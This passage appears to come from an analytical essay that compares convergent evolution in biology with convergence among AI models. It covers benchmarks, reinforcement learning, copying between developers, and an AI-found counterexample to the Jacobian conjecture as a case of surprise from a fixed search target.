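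Both can be right because they predict different things. It may be nearly certain that some microbe will use citrate but very uncertain whether a given population will. Similarly, a forecaster might be confident that some company will build an AI system with a particular ability but have little idea which system will have it or how it will work.

In a forum discussion about contingency, one participant suggested that if a trait evolved many times, that is strong evidence that it is easy to reach, but if it evolved only once, that is weak evidence that it was a fluke. A very useful trait might spread so fast that it left no room for a second version, yet it might still appear every time if evolution were rerun. To illustrate the size of this asymmetry with invented numbers, suppose that ten lineages could each evolve a trait, with a probability of 50% if it is easy to reach and 5% if it is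 a fluke.

| Observation | Probability if easy | Probability if a fluke | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more origins | 0.62 | 0.00006 | about 10,000 |
| One origin, and lineages do not interfere | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| One origin, and the first lineage blocks the others | 0.999 | 0.40 | 2.5 |

If the first lineage to evolve a trait blocks the others from evolving it, a single origin is slight evidence that the trait was easy to evolve. A single origin is strong evidence of a fluke only if the other lineages had a fair chance to evolve the trait. Another participant replied that the case for contingency is stronger when a chance event made the trait possible, as when the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs made room for mammals to diversify.

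Most large language models use the transformer, an architecture that researchers introduced in 2017. These models therefore share a single origin, however many of them there are. Developers adopted the transformer so widely that alternatives received much less investment, so its dominance is little evidence of whether it would emerge again if AI were developed a second time.

Convergence can also depend on an earlier accident. Tree-like plants evolved many times, but only among vascular plants, a group that evolved once and has tissue for carrying water. Separately trained transformers could likewise converge for reasons that apply only to transformers, or only to networks that learn from human text.

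### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Biologists and AI researchers face the same choice between explanations of convergence. *Body-axis organization in tetrapods* describes an "externalist" view, in which selection repeatedly produces the best solution to a recurring problem, and an "internalist" view, in which development can produce only a limited range of bodies. The first corresponds to the demands of an AI system's task, and the second to the limits of a shared architecture and training method.

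In both fields, the answer also depends on the level of description. Orgogozo describes an experiment in which 115 populations of *E. coli* adapted to a higher temperature and acquired more than 1,000 different mutations, most of which seemed to affect just two molecular pathways. In the Core War experiment, behaviour similarly converged while code did not. A forecaster might therefore be able to predict what later AI systems will do, but not how.

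Orgogozo also warns against extrapolating from short periods. Lineages that converge on a nearby good solution may not reach the best one in the long run. Biologists tend to choose striking cases of convergence first and look for a shared cause afterwards. Many animals in snowy places are white, for example, but the snow flea is dark, perhaps because a dark body keeps it warm and it has no predators to hide from. Many species live side by side, which suggests that one environment usually allows many solutions.

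The comparison fails most seriously because AI systems are not developed independently. AI developers publish methods, hire one another's staff and train models on one another's outputs, whereas octopuses and vertebrates could not copy each other. Some animals do use borrowed genes, such as the pea aphids, gall midges and spider mites that make carotenoid pigments with genes their ancestors acquired from fungi. But such borrowing is rare in animals, while AI developers do it routinely, so a trait shared by many AI systems is much weaker evidence of repeated discovery than one shared by many distant animal lineages.

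Mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs, whereas AI developers choose changes they expect to help, which could make their systems converge faster. But developers can also abandon a design and start again, while evolution can only modify organisms that already work, so a feature that seems permanent in AI may last only until someone finds a better architecture.

### Pressures on similarity over time

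Reinforcement learning could make models less alike, because each model trains on its own attempts rather than on text that other models also see. Chance successes early in training can therefore give two models different habits on the same tasks. An OpenAI employee has offered anecdotal support, saying that repeating a training run on the same data with a new random seed produces a slightly different personality. The effect may also be growing, since xAI says Grok 4 used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

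Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards the same results in every laboratory, and varied tasks favour strategies that transfer, such as reward-seeking. Developers came to rely more on reinforcement learning while Patel and colleagues found models' answers growing more alike. Any divergence this caused was therefore too small to reverse the trend, though shared data or copying may have hidden it.

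Shared benchmarks push AI systems towards similarity. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) argues that when researchers judge most work by the same tests, ideas that do not raise the scores may disappear before anyone finds out what they are good for. The paper compares such ideas to traits that evolved for one function and later served another, a process called exaptation. For example, bones that were once part of the jaw became part of the mammalian middle ear.

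In one similar case from the history of AI, neural networks looked weaker on benchmarks around 2000 than a rival method called support vector machines, and the field's attention moved away from them. They became dominant after researchers gained more data, better training methods and graphics chips originally designed for a different purpose. This revival built on the work of researchers who had kept studying neural networks in the meantime.

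Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million research papers as evidence of narrowing. It found that AI tools increase individual researchers' output but narrow the range of topics they study collectively. The analysis concerns research topics, not the behaviour of models. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that computing costs, the structure of the industry and agreement on effective methods also contribute to narrowing.

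They also concede that nobody can observe the ideas that benchmarks eliminated, but reply that conservationists protect species without knowing which will prove essential. This analogy is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much variety benchmarks remove. Researchers could measure that by comparing equally capable models optimised for different tests.

Benchmarks also change over time. Lotfi and colleagues report that leading benchmarks have largely saturated, with top models scoring close to the maximum, and that the field usually responds by creating new ones. Developers therefore select for similar traits at any one time, but those traits change with the benchmarks. This could produce generations like those in the toy example, which are each uniform but differ from one another. If designers choose each new test because current models fail it, the traits selected for also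 depend on the models, as in an arms race.

Copying, including distillation, could also make models more alike while leaving the whole generation dependent on the leading model. An arbitrary choice by one developer can become a common feature, and a new leader can change the whole group.

Specialised environments should make models less alike, and the Core War experiment offers some support for this. Champions evolved against a single opponent in the first round varied more in behaviour than later champions, which had faced many. In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written programs. Together these specialists defeated or tied with 96.3% of the programs, but each one alone did so against only 27.9% on average.

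Companies might likewise train quite different models for law, chip design and robotics, but only if specialist models outperform one general model by enough to justify the cost. Specialised models can also change in the same direction. On Hugging Face, adapted models usually supported fewer languages than the models they were based on, and the language they kept or added was most often English.

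### Surprising results from a fixed target

Searching for a fixed target can produce surprises, so a surprising product is not necessarily a sign of open-ended change. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches or shrinks tiny volumes around each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

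Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map as follows, with u standing for 1 + xy:

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can recover the starting point from the result.

A short calculation can check this, but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) notes that a general map of this degree has 360 adjustable coefficients, while 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must all equal zero.

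Mathematicians soon learned from the surprise. Tao rebuilt the example from the multiplication of simple polynomials. A linear polynomial times a quadratic gives a cubic, and a cubic with three different linear factors can be written as such a product in three ways, depending on which factor is separated from the other two. This is why the example sends three points to the same place. Tao still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) showed how someone could have found a counterexample with elementary mathematics and no AI.

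The result was therefore both novel and learnable in the everyday sense, but people had set the search's target decades earlier. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. A computer could also check whether the answer was right, as their verification shows. A powerful search for anything that passes a fixed test should sometimes find things that nobody had imagined. Both framings lead us to expect such surprises, so this one has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

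A fixed target can also have solutions of different forms. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs counterexamples in every higher dimension. From four dimensions upwards, Gao's explicit examples are not disguised versions of the original with extra variables added. Two AI systems could therefore both disprove the conjecture with quite different maps.

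A longer run of surprising results would not settle whether the open-ended framing is right either. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) reports more than 15 counterexamples found with OpenAI's models in 12 months. Such problems suit AI search because a single counterexample disproves a general claim. But people supplied the conjectures, so the results mainly show how well AI systems can search for answers to existing questions. Stronger evidence for the open-ended framing would be AI systems that kept posing new problems that taught mathematicians something, if a forecaster who knew all their earlier problems still could not predict what kind of problem they would pose next.
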